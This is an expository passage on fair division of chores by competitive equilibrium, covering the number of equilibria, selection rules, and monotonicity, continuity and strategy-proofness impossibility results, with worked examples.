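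Even when everyone can do every chore, the group may want to protect people from the ones they hate most. The 2020 paper considers whether there is an equilibrium in which nobody does a chore that they dislike at or above a chosen rate. If Ruth has disutilities of (1, 10) and Tom has (1, 2), no such equilibrium exists at a threshold of 10, because the only equilibrium gives Ruth 9/20 of b. Deciding whether one exists is also NP-hard in general.

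## Several equilibria, and how to choose among them

When everyone can do every chore, at least one equilibrium exists, and often there are several. All of them are efficient and envy-free, respect fair share and give no group a reason to break away, so people can't use these properties to choose among them. But because every equilibrium is efficient, moving to one with different disutilities always makes somebody worse off. In the running example, Ruth's disutility is 3/4, 1 or 3/2, depending on the equilibrium.

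In what follows, two equilibria count as different only if they give somebody a different disutility.

### Why the number is finite

In any equilibrium, people can trade chores to remove every loop from the graph of who does what, without changing anyone's disutility. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that each loop-free graph fits at most one set of equilibrium disutilities. There are finitely many such graphs, so there are finitely many sets of equilibrium disutilities.

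The proof uses the wage-free test. Two people who share a chore must have equal ratios for it, so their total disutilities are in proportion to their rates for that chore. Following shared chores from person to person fixes these proportions throughout a connected part of the graph. Wages then fix the scale, because the people in a part do all of its chores and earn 1 each, so its wages add up to the number of people in it.

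Suppose Ruth does only a, while Tom does b and some of a. Since they share a, which Tom dislikes twice as much, his disutility must be twice hers. If hers is U, then a pays 1/U and b pays 1/(2U). These wages must add up to 2, so U is 3/4. Some other graphs fail. If Ruth does only b, while Tom does a and some of b, the same calculation gives a wage of 4/3 for a, so Tom would earn more than his income of 1 from a alone. Of the six loop-free graphs in which both people do something, three fail and the other three give the three equilibria.

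The number of loop-free graphs grows very fast, but most of them can't come from an efficient division. Brânzei and Sandomirskiy use this to show that the number of equilibria is at most

min{(2m + 1)^(n(n−1)/2), (2n + 1)^(m(m−1)/2)}

The first figure comes from comparing people in pairs. Every efficient division has a weight for each person. For any two people, each of the m chores has one ratio of weights at which their weighted disutilities are equal. The ratio of their weights in the division either equals one of these m values or lies in one of the m + 1 gaps around them, which gives 2m + 1 possibilities for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Together, the positions of these ratios determine who can do which chore. The second figure comes from comparing chores in pairs, using relative wages instead of weights. For three people and two chores, the two figures are 125 and 7, so there are at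 most seven equilibria.

### Two people: cuts and splits

With two people, we can list all the equilibria by hand. Let rₖ and tₖ be Ruth's and Tom's disutilities for chore k, with the chores numbered from 1 to m so that rₖ/tₖ rises with k. We can merge chores with the same ratio without affecting the equilibria. Efficiency gives Ruth the start of the list and Tom the end, so either the boundary falls between two chores (a cut) or they share one chore (a split).

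Let R be Ruth's disutility from the chores that only she does, and T Tom's from those that only he does. For a cut after chore k, the wage-free test requires rₗ/tₗ ≤ R/T for each of Ruth's chores l and the reverse for each of Tom's. The chores next to the cut are the hardest to satisfy, so a cut is an equilibrium exactly when

rₖ/tₖ ≤ R/T ≤ rₖ₊₁/tₖ₊₁

For a split, suppose Ruth does a fraction x of chore k. Their ratios for it must be equal, which simplifies to

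R/rₖ + x = T/tₖ + (1 − x)

Each side is one person's total disutility, measured in units of the shared chore, and an equilibrium split makes the two sides equal. An x strictly between 0 and 1 does this exactly when R/rₖ and T/tₖ differ by less than 1, and that x is unique.

There are m − 1 places to cut and m chores to split, so two people have at most 2m − 1 equilibria. Bogomolnaia and colleagues give examples that reach this limit for any number of chores. With three chores, Ruth's disutilities in their example are (1, 1, 3) and Tom's are (3, 1, 1):

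| Ruth does | Tom does | Disutilities (Ruth, Tom) | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 of a | 1/6 of a, all of b and c | (5/6, 5/2) | 25/12 |
| a | b and c | (1, 2) | 2 |
| a, 1/2 of b | 1/2 of b, c | (3/2, 3/2) | 9/4 |
| a and b | c | (2, 1) | 2 |
| a and b, 1/6 of c | 5/6 of c | (5/2, 5/6) | 25/12 |

From top to bottom, Ruth does steadily worse and Tom does better. Each has a fair share of 5/2, so Tom does no better than his fair share in the first equilibrium, and Ruth does no better than hers in the last.

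### Two chores and three people

With two chores, we can order the people instead. Let ρᵢ be person i's disutility for a divided by their disutility for b, and number the people so that ρᵢ rises with i. People whose ratio is below the wage ratio pₐ/p_b do only a, those above it do only b, and only someone exactly at it is willing to do both.

In a cut, the first i people share a equally and the others share b. Everyone earns 1, so a pays i and b pays n − i, and this is an equilibrium when ρᵢ ≤ i/(n − i) ≤ ρᵢ₊₁. In a split, person i does some of both chores, so the wages must be proportional to i's disutilities. The people before i earn i − 1 from a and those after i earn n − i from b. Both chores must pay more than this to leave some work for i, which requires

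(i − 1)/(n − i + 1) < ρᵢ < i/(n − i)

For the last person, the upper limit is infinite. With n − 1 possible cuts and n possible splits, there are at most 2n − 1 equilibria. A group reaches this maximum if every person's ratio falls in their own interval. For six people, the intervals meet at 1/5, 1/2, 1, 2 and 5. In such a group, each person is the splitter in one of the equilibria. The wages in that equilibrium are proportional to the splitter's disutilities, so the splitter gets exactly their fair share.

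A group of three is enough to see this. Let Ruth's disutilities be (1, 3), Tom's (3, 1) and Mira's (1, 1). Their ratios are 1/3, 3 and 1, and the intervals meet at 1/2 and 2, so there are five equilibria:

| Wages (a, b) | Who does a | Who does b | Disutilities (Ruth, Tom, Mira) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3/4, 9/4) | Ruth | Ruth 1/9, Tom 4/9, Mira 4/9 | (4/3, 4/9, 4/9) |
| (1, 2) | Ruth | Tom 1/2, Mira 1/2 | (1, 1/2, 1/2) |
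| (3/2, 3/2) | Ruth 2/3, Mira 1/3 | Tom 2/3, Mira 1/3 | (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) |
| (2, 1) | Ruth 1/2, Mira 1/2 | Tom | (1/2, 1, 1/2) |
| (9/4, 3/4) | Ruth 4/9, Mira 4/9, Tom 1/9 | Tom | (4/9, 4/3, 4/9) |

Ruth and Tom each have a fair share of 4/3, and Mira's is 2/3. Mira does worst in the middle equilibrium, which looks the most balanced but leaves her no better off than an equal split. She does better when she helps only one of the other two.

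### Exponentially many equilibria

The three middle rows are the smallest case of the example that Bogomolnaia and colleagues use to show that the number of equilibria can grow exponentially. Their example extends the earlier one, with three specialists and one flexible person, to n people and n − 1 chores. As before, each specialist has disutility 1 for their own chore and 3 for every other, and the flexible person has disutility 1 for every chore.

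For every nonempty set of q chores, there is an equilibrium in which those chores pay (q + 1)/q each and the others pay 1. The flexible person does 1/(q + 1) of each chore in the set, and that chore's specialist does the rest. The remaining specialists do their own chores alone. The flexible person and the specialists who get help each have a disutility of q/(q + 1), and everyone else has 1. For the flexible person, this ranges from 1/2, when they help with a single chore, to (n − 1)/n, their fair share, when they help with all of them. Different sets give different equilibria, so there are at least 2^(n−1) − 1.

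This count leaves out equilibria in which specialists take on one another's chores, like the first and last rows of the table. To include them, sort the specialists' chores into three groups:

- **Top wage.** The specialists do part of these chores, and others do the rest.
- **A third of the top wage.** The specialists do these chores alone and earn the rest of their requirement from the top-paid chores, which suit them equally well at these wages.
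- **A wage of 1.** The specialists do these chores alone and nothing else.

Every way of sorting the chores that puts at least one chore in the top group gives exactly one equilibrium, so there are 3^(n−1) − 2^(n−1) in total. With six people and five chores, this is 211, compared with 31 from the first count.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues adapt the example to n people and m chores. In their 2017 papers, they state that there can be as many as 2^min(n,m) − 1 equilibria if n and m differ, and 2^(n−1) − 1 if they are equal. Brânzei and Sandomirskiy cite the first formula without the exception for n = m. The formulas don't conflict, because both give numbers that examples can reach, not upper limits. For two people and two chores, the second formula gives only 1, but the running example has three equilibria.

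With three people and three chores, the formulas give 7 and 3, but a larger version of the running example has 13 equilibria. In this version, each person has a disutility of 1 for their own chore and 2 for each of the other two. In one equilibrium, everyone does their own chore. In six, one person helps one other. In three, one person helps both others, and in the last three, two people help the third. Bogomolnaia and colleagues don't guess the largest possible number for groups of general size.

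### Why the number is usually odd

All the counts so far are odd. For two people, this is because the Nash product is zero at both ends of the efficient frontier and positive in between. Except in borderline cases, splits are its peaks and cuts are its valleys. Peaks and valleys alternate, starting and ending with a peak, so there is one more peak than valleys and the total is odd. A similar argument about the order of cuts and splits shows the same for two chores.

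An even number of equilibria requires an exact coincidence. In the three-chore example for two people, if Tom's disutility for a falls from 3 to 2, the first split merges with the cut below it, which leaves four equilibria. At the wages for that cut, Tom is exactly indifferent between a, which he doesn't do, and the chores he does. If his disutility for a falls further, to 1.9, the cut is no longer an equilibrium either, and three remain.

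Bogomolnaia and colleagues conjectured that the number of equilibria is almost always odd, for any number of people and chores. Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues (2020) say that a theorem in *Competitive Allocation of a Mixed Manna* settles the conjecture. Their proof joins the equilibria by paths along the edges of a polyhedron. One path comes in from outside and ends at an equilibrium. Every other path that starts at an equilibrium ends at a different one, so the remaining equilibria form pairs and the total is odd.

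The theorem assumes that no polynomial equation links the problem's parameters, which include the share of each chore that people start with. Read literally, this assumption excludes equal shares, because they satisfy such an equation. The result still holds for equal shares whenever a small change in the shares neither creates nor removes an equilibrium.

### Choosing the largest Nash product

A group could settle on one division by choosing the efficient one with the largest Nash product. This is always an equilibrium, as the existence proof showed. Multiplying one person's numbers by a constant multiplies every product by that constant, so it can't change the choice. Bogomolnaia and colleagues propose this selection and prove that, with additive disutilities, it is almost always unique. They call it natural but acknowledge that they have no specific normative arguments for it.

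The running example suggests a normative argument against this selection. It excludes the equal outcome, whose product of disutilities is 1, and leaves a tie between the two lopsided ones, whose product is 9/8. If Ruth and Tom tossed a coin to break the tie, each would have an expected disutility of 9/8, the average of 3/4 and 3/2. The excluded equilibrium would give each of them a disutility of 1 for certain.

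The loss grows as their tastes differ more. In the earlier version where each finds one chore 99 times as unpleasant as the other, the coin toss would give each an expected disutility of about 25 instead of 1.

This happens because the equal outcome is a cut, meaning that it splits no chore. With two people, cuts are normally local minima of the product, so choosing the largest product almost always means splitting a chore, even when the equal outcome doesn't require it. In the three-chore example, the equal outcome does split a chore and has the largest product, 9/4, so the same rule works well. It is hard to see why fairness should depend on whether the equal outcome splits a chore.

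### The median, the most equal equilibrium and a vote

If there are only two people or two chores, the equilibria have a natural order, and Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the median. In the running example, this is the equal outcome. But with three people, the median in the table above is the middle row, which gives Mira only her fair share.

The median also depends on equilibria that the group doesn't choose. In the three-chore example, the median is (3/2, 3/2) when Tom's disutility for a is 2.1. When it is 1.9, two equilibria at one end of the list disappear and the median is (2, 1). A small change in Tom's dislike of a chore that he does in neither division therefore raises Ruth's disutility by a third, even though the old median is still an equilibrium. No rule for selecting a single equilibrium avoids all jumps, as the next section explains. With more than two people and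 more than two chores, the equilibria also have no obvious order from which to take a median.

Brânzei and Sandomirskiy mention two other options: choosing the most egalitarian equilibrium, or letting people vote.

"Most egalitarian" needs a common scale, because raw disutilities aren't comparable between people. One candidate is each person's disutility from their share as a fraction of their disutility from the whole pile. In the running example, the equal outcome is again the most egalitarian by this measure, with both people at a third. In the group of three, the middle row gives everyone a disutility of 2/3, but the fraction is a third for Mira and only a sixth for Ruth and Tom. If the aim is to make the largest fraction as small as possible, the second and fourth rows are better, because nobody's fraction is above a quarter. Those two rows tie, and they differ in whether Ruth or Tom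 does a whole chore alone.

Two people can't choose an equilibrium by voting, because whatever is better for one is worse for the other. With three people, two can outvote the third. Tom and Mira both prefer the first row of the table to each of the next three, and Ruth and Mira both prefer the last row to those three. The first and last rows tie because Mira is indifferent between them. Majority voting therefore leads to one of the two outcomes in which Ruth or Tom has three times the disutility of everyone else. The fair share guarantee caps the outvoted person's disutility at 4/3, but voting gives that person nothing better than this guarantee.

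Choosing the median, the most equal equilibrium or the winner of a vote over all the options also requires the complete list of equilibria, which can be exponentially long. Brânzei and Sandomirskiy see a negligible chance of computing the median without the whole list. They left open whether a single equilibrium can be found quickly, which would at least provide a practical way to select one. In November 2026, Kroer and colleagues and, independently, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete*, proved that finding an exact equilibrium is as hard as any problem in the class CLS, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Any rule that always selects an exact equilibrium is therefore at least as hard to compute.

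## Continuity and monotonicity: properties that fail for chores

People who let a rule divide their chores might expect that small errors in their reports will have small effects, that reducing the work will hurt nobody, and that adding another person will not hurt anyone who was already helping. The competitive rule for goods has the corresponding three properties. For chores, no rule that selects a single competitive equilibrium has any of them. The first two also conflict with fairness and efficiency more generally, even for rules that don't use wages.

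### Small changes in taste

A rule is single-valued if it gives each person exactly one disutility in every problem. It is continuous if these disutilities vary continuously with the numbers people report. Megiddo and Vazirani showed that the competitive rule for goods is continuous.

For chores, Bogomolnaia and colleagues note that the set of equilibrium disutilities is only upper hemicontinuous, so a small change in tastes can remove an equilibrium but can't create one far from all the existing ones. If a group's selection rule had picked the removed equilibrium, the outcome has to jump.

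Two people and two chores are enough to make a jump unavoidable. The running example, where Ruth's disutilities are (1, 2) and Tom's are (2, 1), can be approached from two directions:

- **Start with Ruth at (1, 2) and Tom at (2, 3).** In the only equilibrium, Ruth does all of a and a quarter of b, with a disutility of 3/2. Now lower Tom's disutility for b gradually from 3 to 1. This division remains an equilibrium throughout. Others appear along the way, but Ruth's disutility is at most 1 in all of them, so a continuous rule has to keep her at 3/2.
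- **Start with Ruth at (3, 2) and Tom at (2, 1).** In the only equilibrium, Tom does all of b and a quarter of a, with a disutility of 3/2. Now lower Ruth's disutility for a gradually from 3 to 1. By the same reasoning, a continuous rule has to keep Tom at 3/2.

Both paths end at the running example, where no equilibrium gives both people 3/2. No selection from the competitive rule is therefore continuous.

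With two people, a rule that doesn't use wages can avoid the problem. Their efficient and envy-free divisions form an unbroken line, from the one where Ruth gets exactly her fair share to the one where Tom gets his. The egalitarian rule picks a division on this line that changes continuously with their tastes.

### The continuity theorem

Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that with at least four people and at least two chores, no single-valued rule is efficient, envy-free and continuous. The theorem doesn't assume that the rule uses wages, so it also applies to single-valued rules that aren't based on competitive equilibrium.

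The proof for two chores describes all the efficient and envy-free divisions. As in the count of equilibria for two chores, people are numbered in increasing order of ρᵢ, the ratio of their disutility for a to their disutility for b. In an efficient division, people with low ratios do a, people with high ratios do b, and at most one person does both. If nobody envies anyone, everyone who does only a does the same amount of it, and likewise for b. Every efficient and envy-free division therefore has one person i who does some amount x of a and y of b, while the people before i share the rest of a equally and the people after i share the rest of b equally.

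These divisions form a chain with one link for each person i. Neighboring links meet at a single division, the cut between persons i and i + 1, where nobody does both chores. A division that changes gradually can pass from one link to the next only through this cut. Person i, who does 1/i of a there, must not prefer 1/(n − i) of b, and person i + 1 must not prefer the reverse. The cut is therefore envy-free exactly when

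ρᵢ ≤ i/(n − i) ≤ ρᵢ₊₁

This is also the condition for the cut to be an equilibrium. Wherever it fails, the chain of envy-free divisions breaks.

For an example with four people, let Omar join Ruth, Mira and Tom, with these disutilities:

| | a | b | Ratio ρᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 5 | 1/5 |
| Mira | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| Omar | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Tom | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The three cuts require ratios on either side of 1/3, 1 and 3. Only the middle cut is envy-free. In it, Ruth and Mira each do half of a, and Omar and Tom each do half of b. If Ruth did all of a and the others each did a third of b, Mira's disutility would be 4/3, and she would rather do Ruth's work, which she rates at 1. In the last cut, Omar envies Tom for the same reason.

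The efficient and envy-free divisions therefore fall into three separate pieces:

- **Ruth's piece.** Ruth does all of a and between 1/16 and 1/10 of b, and the others share the rest of b equally. If she did less of b, Mira would envy her, and if she did more, she would envy the others.
- **The middle piece.** This contains the even division just described and others in which Mira or Omar does some of both chores.
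- **Tom's piece.** Tom does all of b and between 1/16 and 1/10 of a, and the others share the rest of a equally.

Ruth's disutility is at least 21/16, or about 1.31, in her own piece. In the other two pieces she does only chore a, so her disutility is at most 1.

Suppose a rule selects a division from the middle piece or Tom's piece. Now let Omar's and Tom's disutility for b rise gradually from 1 to 6. Ruth's piece stays the same, because its limits depend only on her tastes and Mira's. The other two pieces merge when the disutility reaches 4/3. At 4, the merged piece has shrunk to just the even division, and above 4 that disappears as well, because Omar would rather do half of a than half of b.

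Only Ruth's piece is left. If the rule kept the even division for as long as possible, her disutility would jump from 1/2 to at least 21/16, although neither her tastes nor Mira's had changed. The rule could jump earlier, but it would still have to cross the gap between 1 and 21/16.

Suppose the rule starts from Ruth's piece. If Ruth's and Mira's disutility for a rises from 1 to 6 instead, only Tom's piece remains, and Tom's disutility has to jump from at most 1 to at least 21/16. So one of these two changes forces a jump whichever piece the rule starts from.

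The same method works for larger groups. Splitting b into identical smaller chores extends the result to more chores and leaves the possible disutilities unchanged. The introduction to the paper on mixtures of goods and chores states that three people are enough, but its theorem requires four. The proof needs two people at each end of the order because Mira isolates Ruth's piece and Omar isolates Tom's.

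### How many pieces there can be

With two chores and n people, the largest possible number of pieces is (2n + 1)/3, rounded down. This gives two pieces for three people, three for four people, and seven for ten people.

An isolated piece like Ruth's can also occur in the middle of the order. Link i contains one exactly when the ratios of persons i − 1, i and i + 1 all lie strictly between (i − 1)/(n − i + 1) and i/(n − i). The cuts at both ends of the link then cause envy, but some divisions between them are envy-free. At either end of the order, only two people's ratios need to lie in this interval. A problem with as many pieces as possible alternates between isolated pieces and pieces built around an envy-free cut.

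Tiny differences in taste can split the set of efficient and envy-free divisions into disconnected pieces. In an example by Bogomolnaia and colleagues, two people have disutilities of (1, 4) and two have (4, 1), and the set is connected. Lowering the 4 slightly for one person in each pair splits it into three pieces. The equilibria hardly change, but the divisions that used to connect them are no longer both efficient and envy-free.

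It is an open question how many pieces there can be with more than two chores. With two goods there is always one piece, but whether this holds for any number of goods is also open. Either way, a continuous rule exists for goods, because the competitive rule is continuous.

### Less work should hurt nobody

Resource monotonicity requires that having more of a good never reduces anyone's utility and that having less of a chore never increases anyone's disutility. People who share ownership of goods or responsibility for work should gain or lose together. If a division rule violates this property, someone may be worse off when the total workload shrinks, and so have a reason to find extra work for the group.

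With additive utilities, the competitive rule for goods has this property. *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* (Segal-Halevi and Sziklai, 2015) proves it even for resources such as land or time, where each person may value every part differently. For separate goods, a short proof uses the fact that each good goes only to people with the highest ratio uᵢₐ/Uᵢ.

1. Suppose the supply grows and some people, the losers, end up with less utility than before.
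2. A loser's ratios have all risen, because Uᵢ has fallen. Nobody else's ratios have risen.
3. Any good that a loser held before must therefore go entirely to losers now.
4. Together, the losers have at least everything they had before, yet each of them is worse off. They could all gain by going back to their old bundles, so the new division is inefficient, which is impossible in equilibrium.

The argument breaks down for chores because the test is reversed, so someone whose disutility rises qualifies for more work instead of less.

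The result for goods depends on additive utilities. If people want goods only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, no efficient rule that respects fair share is resource monotonic, even for two people and two goods. For chores, the same conflict arises even when disutilities are additive.

### Why fair share and resource monotonicity conflict

The impossibility proof by Bogomolnaia and colleagues needs only two people and two chores. Let Ruth's disutilities be (1, 4) and Tom's (4, 1), and take any efficient, single-valued rule that respects fair share.

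1. If Ruth did a and Tom did b, each would have a disutility of 1. An efficient rule can't leave both of them above 1, so at least one has a disutility of at most 1. Suppose this is Ruth.
2. Now shrink chore a to a ninth of its size. Doing all that remains of it would give Ruth a disutility of 1/9 and Tom a disutility of 4/9.
3. Tom's fair share is now half of 4/9 + 1, which is 13/18. Doing all of b would give him a disutility of 1, so he can do at most 13/18 of it.
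4. Ruth must do the remaining 5/18 of b or more, which gives her a disutility of at least 4 × 5/18 = 10/9.

Ruth's disutility has risen from at most 1 to at least 10/9, even though there is less work to do. If instead Tom has a disutility of at most 1 in the first step, shrinking b rather than a hurts him in the same way.

The example removes work that suits Ruth. Once most of a is gone, nearly all the remaining work is b, and under fair share Tom can't be made to do it alone. The proof doesn't use wages, so it applies to every efficient rule that respects fair share, including the egalitarian rule. Requiring envy-freeness doesn't avoid the problem, because envy-freeness implies fair share.

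Under the competitive rule, Ruth's loss can be much larger than the proof requires. Suppose the group starts from the equilibrium in which she and Tom both have a disutility of 1. After chore a shrinks, the only equilibrium has wages of 2/37 for what is left of a and 72/37 for b. Ruth does all of a and 35/72 of b, and her disutility rises to 37/18, or about 2.06. Tom's falls to 37/72, or about 0.51.

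The rule still fails monotonicity if the group can choose among equilibria. For rules with several outcomes, Segal-Halevi and Sziklai use a lenient definition, which requires only that for each outcome before an improvement, some outcome after it is at least as good for everyone. In this example, the rule violates even this definition when it is applied to chores, because the smaller problem has only one equilibrium and Ruth is worse off in it.

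Bogomolnaia and colleagues' 2017 paper on additive utilities states the impossibility for three or more people, but the argument above proves it for two, as the paper on mixtures says. To extend it to four people, let two have disutilities of (1, 10) and two have (10, 1). Under an efficient rule, at least one pair does only the chore it prefers, so its members' disutilities add up to at most 1. Suppose this is the first pair, and shrink a to a twentieth of its size. Each member of the second pair now has a fair share of 3/8, so together they do at most three quarters of b. The first pair must do at least a quarter of b, so its total disutility rises to at least 2.5 and at least one member is worse off. Adding more chores that people barely mind doesn't change the conclusion.

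### An extra pair of hands

Population monotonicity concerns changes in who shares the items, rather than in the items themselves. When someone joins to share a fixed set of goods, no existing participant should gain, and when someone joins to share a fixed set of chores, no existing participant should lose.

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that the competitive rule for goods has this property too. The proof above works with one change. Suppose someone leaves and some of those who stay get less utility. Their ratios have risen, so they must still hold everything they held before, and the same contradiction follows.

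Economists have conjectured that, for chores, no single-valued selection from the competitive rule is population monotonic, and an example with two chores confirms this. Ruth's disutilities are (10, 10), Omar's are (11, 10) and Tom's are (19, 10). Mira, whose disutilities are (20, 10), then joins them.

| | Wages (a, b) | Who does a | Who does b | Tom's disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Mira | (11/7, 10/7) | Ruth 7/11, Omar 4/11 | Omar 3/10, Tom 7/10 | 7 |
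| With Mira | (76/29, 40/29) | Ruth 29/76, Omar 29/76, Tom 18/76 | Tom 11/40, Mira 29/40 | 7.25 |

The conditions for cuts and splits with two chores imply that each group has only one equilibrium. The first three people have ratios of 1, 1.1 and 1.9, which all lie between the limits 1/2 and 2, so there is no equilibrium cut and only Omar can do both chores. Adding Mira, whose ratio is 2, changes the limits to 1/3, 1 and 3. There is again no equilibrium cut, but now only Tom can do both chores.

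Each case has only one equilibrium, so Tom is worse off after Mira joins under any selection rule. She takes over most of b, which he used to do, and he has to help with a, which he dislikes almost twice as much. His loss is small, and the fair share guarantee limits it, since his disutility can't exceed what he would get from an equal split. That limit was about 9.67 before Mira joined and is 7.25 afterwards, which is exactly his disutility in the new equilibrium.

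Unlike the two impossibility theorems, this example concerns only the competitive rule. The egalitarian rule, for instance, is efficient, respects fair share and is population monotonic. It measures each person's disutility as a fraction of what they would bear if they did all the chores, and minimizes the largest fraction. A newcomer could take a little work from everyone, so the largest fraction falls when the group grows. The example doesn't show whether some other efficient and envy-free rule could be population monotonic.

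### Which properties can go together

Each impossibility theorem combines three requirements, and any two of the three are compatible. Four simple rules show this:

| Rule | Efficient | Envy-free | Fair share | Continuous | Resource monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split every chore equally | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Egalitarian rule | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Competitive rule, selecting one equilibrium | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
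| One fixed person does everything | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

A "no" means that the rule does not satisfy the property in every problem. The last rule, which gives one person all the work, is efficient because any change that helped that person would burden somebody else. Nobody would recommend this rule, but it shows that efficiency and resource monotonicity conflict only when fair share is also required.

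Which requirement to give up depends on how the group will use the rule. Flatmates who divide a fixed list of chores once may never notice that the rule violates resource monotonicity, but a department that divides its teaching every year will. Discontinuity matters even for a single division, because people rarely report their preferences exactly.

The United States has faced a similar choice in dividing House seats among the states. Under an earlier method, a larger House could have left Alabama with fewer seats. The current method avoids such paradoxes but does not satisfy the quota rule, a basic guarantee of proportionality. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai take this as evidence that monotonicity is as important to fairness as proportionality.

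## Misreporting, and the comparison with the egalitarian rule

The results so far assume that people truthfully report how much they dislike each chore, but someone may get less work by reporting false numbers. The competitive rule gives some protection against this because its division doesn't depend on how strongly people dislike the chores they don't do. The egalitarian rule lacks this protection, but it avoids several of the competitive rule's problems with chores.

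### Lost bids

Bogomolnaia and colleagues treat each reported disutility as a bid. Ruth's bid for a chore is lost if she does none of it. A rule is independent of lost bids if every division it selects stays selected when someone raises a bid that is lost in that division. For example, if the rule selects a division in which Ruth does no vacuuming, it must still select that division after she reports disliking vacuuming more.

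The wage-free test shows that the competitive rule has this property. Ruth does no vacuuming, so her total disutility doesn't depend on her bid for it. A higher bid raises only her ratio for the vacuuming, which the test requires to be at least as high as that of whoever does it.

Ruth can also lower a lost bid without disturbing the equilibrium, as long as the bid is still at least the chore's wage times her total disutility. In the equal outcome of the running example, b pays 1 and Ruth's total disutility is 1, so she could report any number from 1 upwards for b instead of her true 2.

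Lies about chores one avoids are the easiest to get away with. As the paper points out, it is presumably harder to check afterwards how much Ruth dislikes work that she never does.

### Maskin monotonicity

Independence of lost bids is closely related to Maskin monotonicity, a condition named after the economist Eric Maskin. Suppose a rule selects a division, and people's tastes then change. A Maskin monotonic rule must still select that division if, for each person, every bundle that was at least as unpleasant as their own remains at least as unpleasant.

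With additive disutilities, the strength of this condition depends on which bundles people compare. Suppose first that they compare all bundles, including those with more than one unit of a chore. If Ruth does some of each of two chores, she could exchange one for the other in either direction, so their relative disutility must stay the same. If she does none of a third chore, she could only take on more of it, so its disutility may rise but not fall. Apart from rescaling, the permitted changes are exactly increases in lost bids, so the two conditions are equivalent.

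In their 2017 papers, Bogomolnaia and colleagues compare only bundles with at most one unit of each chore. If Ruth does all of a chore, she can only do less of it, so its disutility may also fall. Under this limit, Maskin monotonicity also requires the rule to still choose the same division after such a fall, so independence of lost bids is only half of the condition.

The competitive rule fails the other half. In one equilibrium of the running example, Ruth does all of a and a quarter of b. If her disutility for a falls from 1 to 1/2, her ratio for b rises to 2 while Tom's stays at 4/3, so the division fails the test. At the old wages, she would now prefer to do one and a half units of a, a bundle the competitive rule lets her consider.

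### Why the competitive outcomes are hard to avoid

Independence of lost bids almost characterizes the competitive rule. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that any efficient rule that has this property and satisfies either equal treatment of equals or fair share must select every competitive division. Similar results for broader classes of preferences date back to 1979.

The theorem makes two background assumptions about rules. First, multiplying one person's numbers by a positive constant does not change which divisions a rule selects. Second, if a rule selects a division, it also selects every other division that leaves each person's disutility unchanged.

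The proof starts from any competitive division, with wages pₐ and disutilities Uᵢ, and shows that the rule must select it:

1. Imagine a problem in which everyone's disutility for each chore equals its wage. The disutilities then add up to n in every division.
2. Everyone now has the same tastes, so equal treatment requires everyone to have a disutility of 1. Fair share requires the same, because nobody may exceed 1 and the total is n.
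3. The competitive division does this, since everyone earns 1 in it. The rule must therefore select it in the imagined problem.
4. Multiply each person's numbers by Uᵢ. Person i's disutility for chore a becomes Uᵢpₐ, and the selected divisions stay the same.
5. For chores that person i does, Uᵢpₐ is already the real disutility uᵢₐ. For the others, uᵢₐ is at least as high, so all the remaining differences are lost bids that need raising. Raise them to their real values, and independence of lost bids keeps the division selected.

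In the equilibrium with wages of (4/3, 2/3), Ruth's disutility is 3/4 and Tom's is 3/2. In the imagined problem, both have disutilities of (4/3, 2/3). Multiplying these by each person's equilibrium disutility gives Ruth (1, 1/2) and Tom (2, 1). Tom's numbers now match his real ones, and Ruth's differ only for b, which she doesn't do. Raising her bid for b from 1/2 to 2 restores the original problem.

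The competitive rule is the most selective rule that meets the conditions. Other rules that meet them may select additional divisions. For example, one such rule selects every efficient division that respects fair share.

### What each condition rules out

Without the equal treatment and fair share conditions, a group could require people to earn fixed but unequal amounts. If Ruth always had to earn twice as much as Tom, the rule would be efficient and independent of lost bids, but it would treat them differently even if their tastes were identical.

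Without independence of lost bids, the egalitarian rule qualifies. It is efficient, treats equals equally and respects fair share.

Efficiency matters less than it appears to in the theorem, because the proof uses it only in the imagined problem, where every division is efficient anyway. Dropping the requirement also allows rules that select some wasteful divisions, such as the rule that selects every division respecting fair share, but those rules still select all the competitive divisions.

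Bogomolnaia and colleagues argue that efficiency is needed. Their counterexample is a version of the competitive rule in which everyone must do the same total number of units, but this version conflicts with the second background assumption instead. In the imagined problem from the example, Ruth could do three quarters of chore a and Tom the rest, giving each a disutility of 1. The assumption requires the rule to select this division, and independence of lost bids then requires the same division in the running example. The equal-units version can't select it there, because Ruth does only three quarters of a unit and Tom does one and a quarter.

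The competitive rule is the only single-outcome rule that meets the theorem's conditions for goods, but no single-outcome rule meets them for chores, because it would have to select every equilibrium when there are several. A rule that picks one equilibrium is efficient and respects fair share, so it must violate independence of lost bids in some problems.

This can have a large effect. Suppose the group always picks the equilibrium with the largest Nash product. Let Ruth's disutilities for chores a and b be (1, 1.9) and Tom's (2, 1). In one equilibrium, Ruth does three quarters of a and none of b, and the product is 1.125. In another, she does all of a and part of b, and the product is about 1.11, so the group picks the first. If Ruth raises her lost bid for b to 2.1, the second product rises to about 1.14 and the group switches to that equilibrium, which roughly doubles her disutility.

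Ruth can also exploit the switch by misreporting. If her true disutility for b is 2.1 and she reports it honestly, her total disutility is 1.55. If she reports 1.9 instead, her total falls to 0.75.

### Why some misreporting always pays

A rule is strategy-proof, or truthful, if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Schummer's *Strategy-proofness versus efficiency on restricted domains* proved that every efficient, strategy-proof rule for dividing goods between two people with additive preferences is dictatorial. Cho and Thomson's *Strategy-proofness in private good economies with linear preferences* (2023) showed that no rule for dividing goods among n people is efficient and strategy-proof and also treats equals equally.

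*When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to extend the result for two people to chores. A rule for goods is applied as if the disutilities were values, and the two bundles are then swapped. Each person ends up with the chores that the rule did not assign to them, so getting the most "value" in the first step means getting the least disutility after the swap. This method preserves both truthfulness and efficiency, so any truthful and efficient rule for two people must always give all the chores to the same person.

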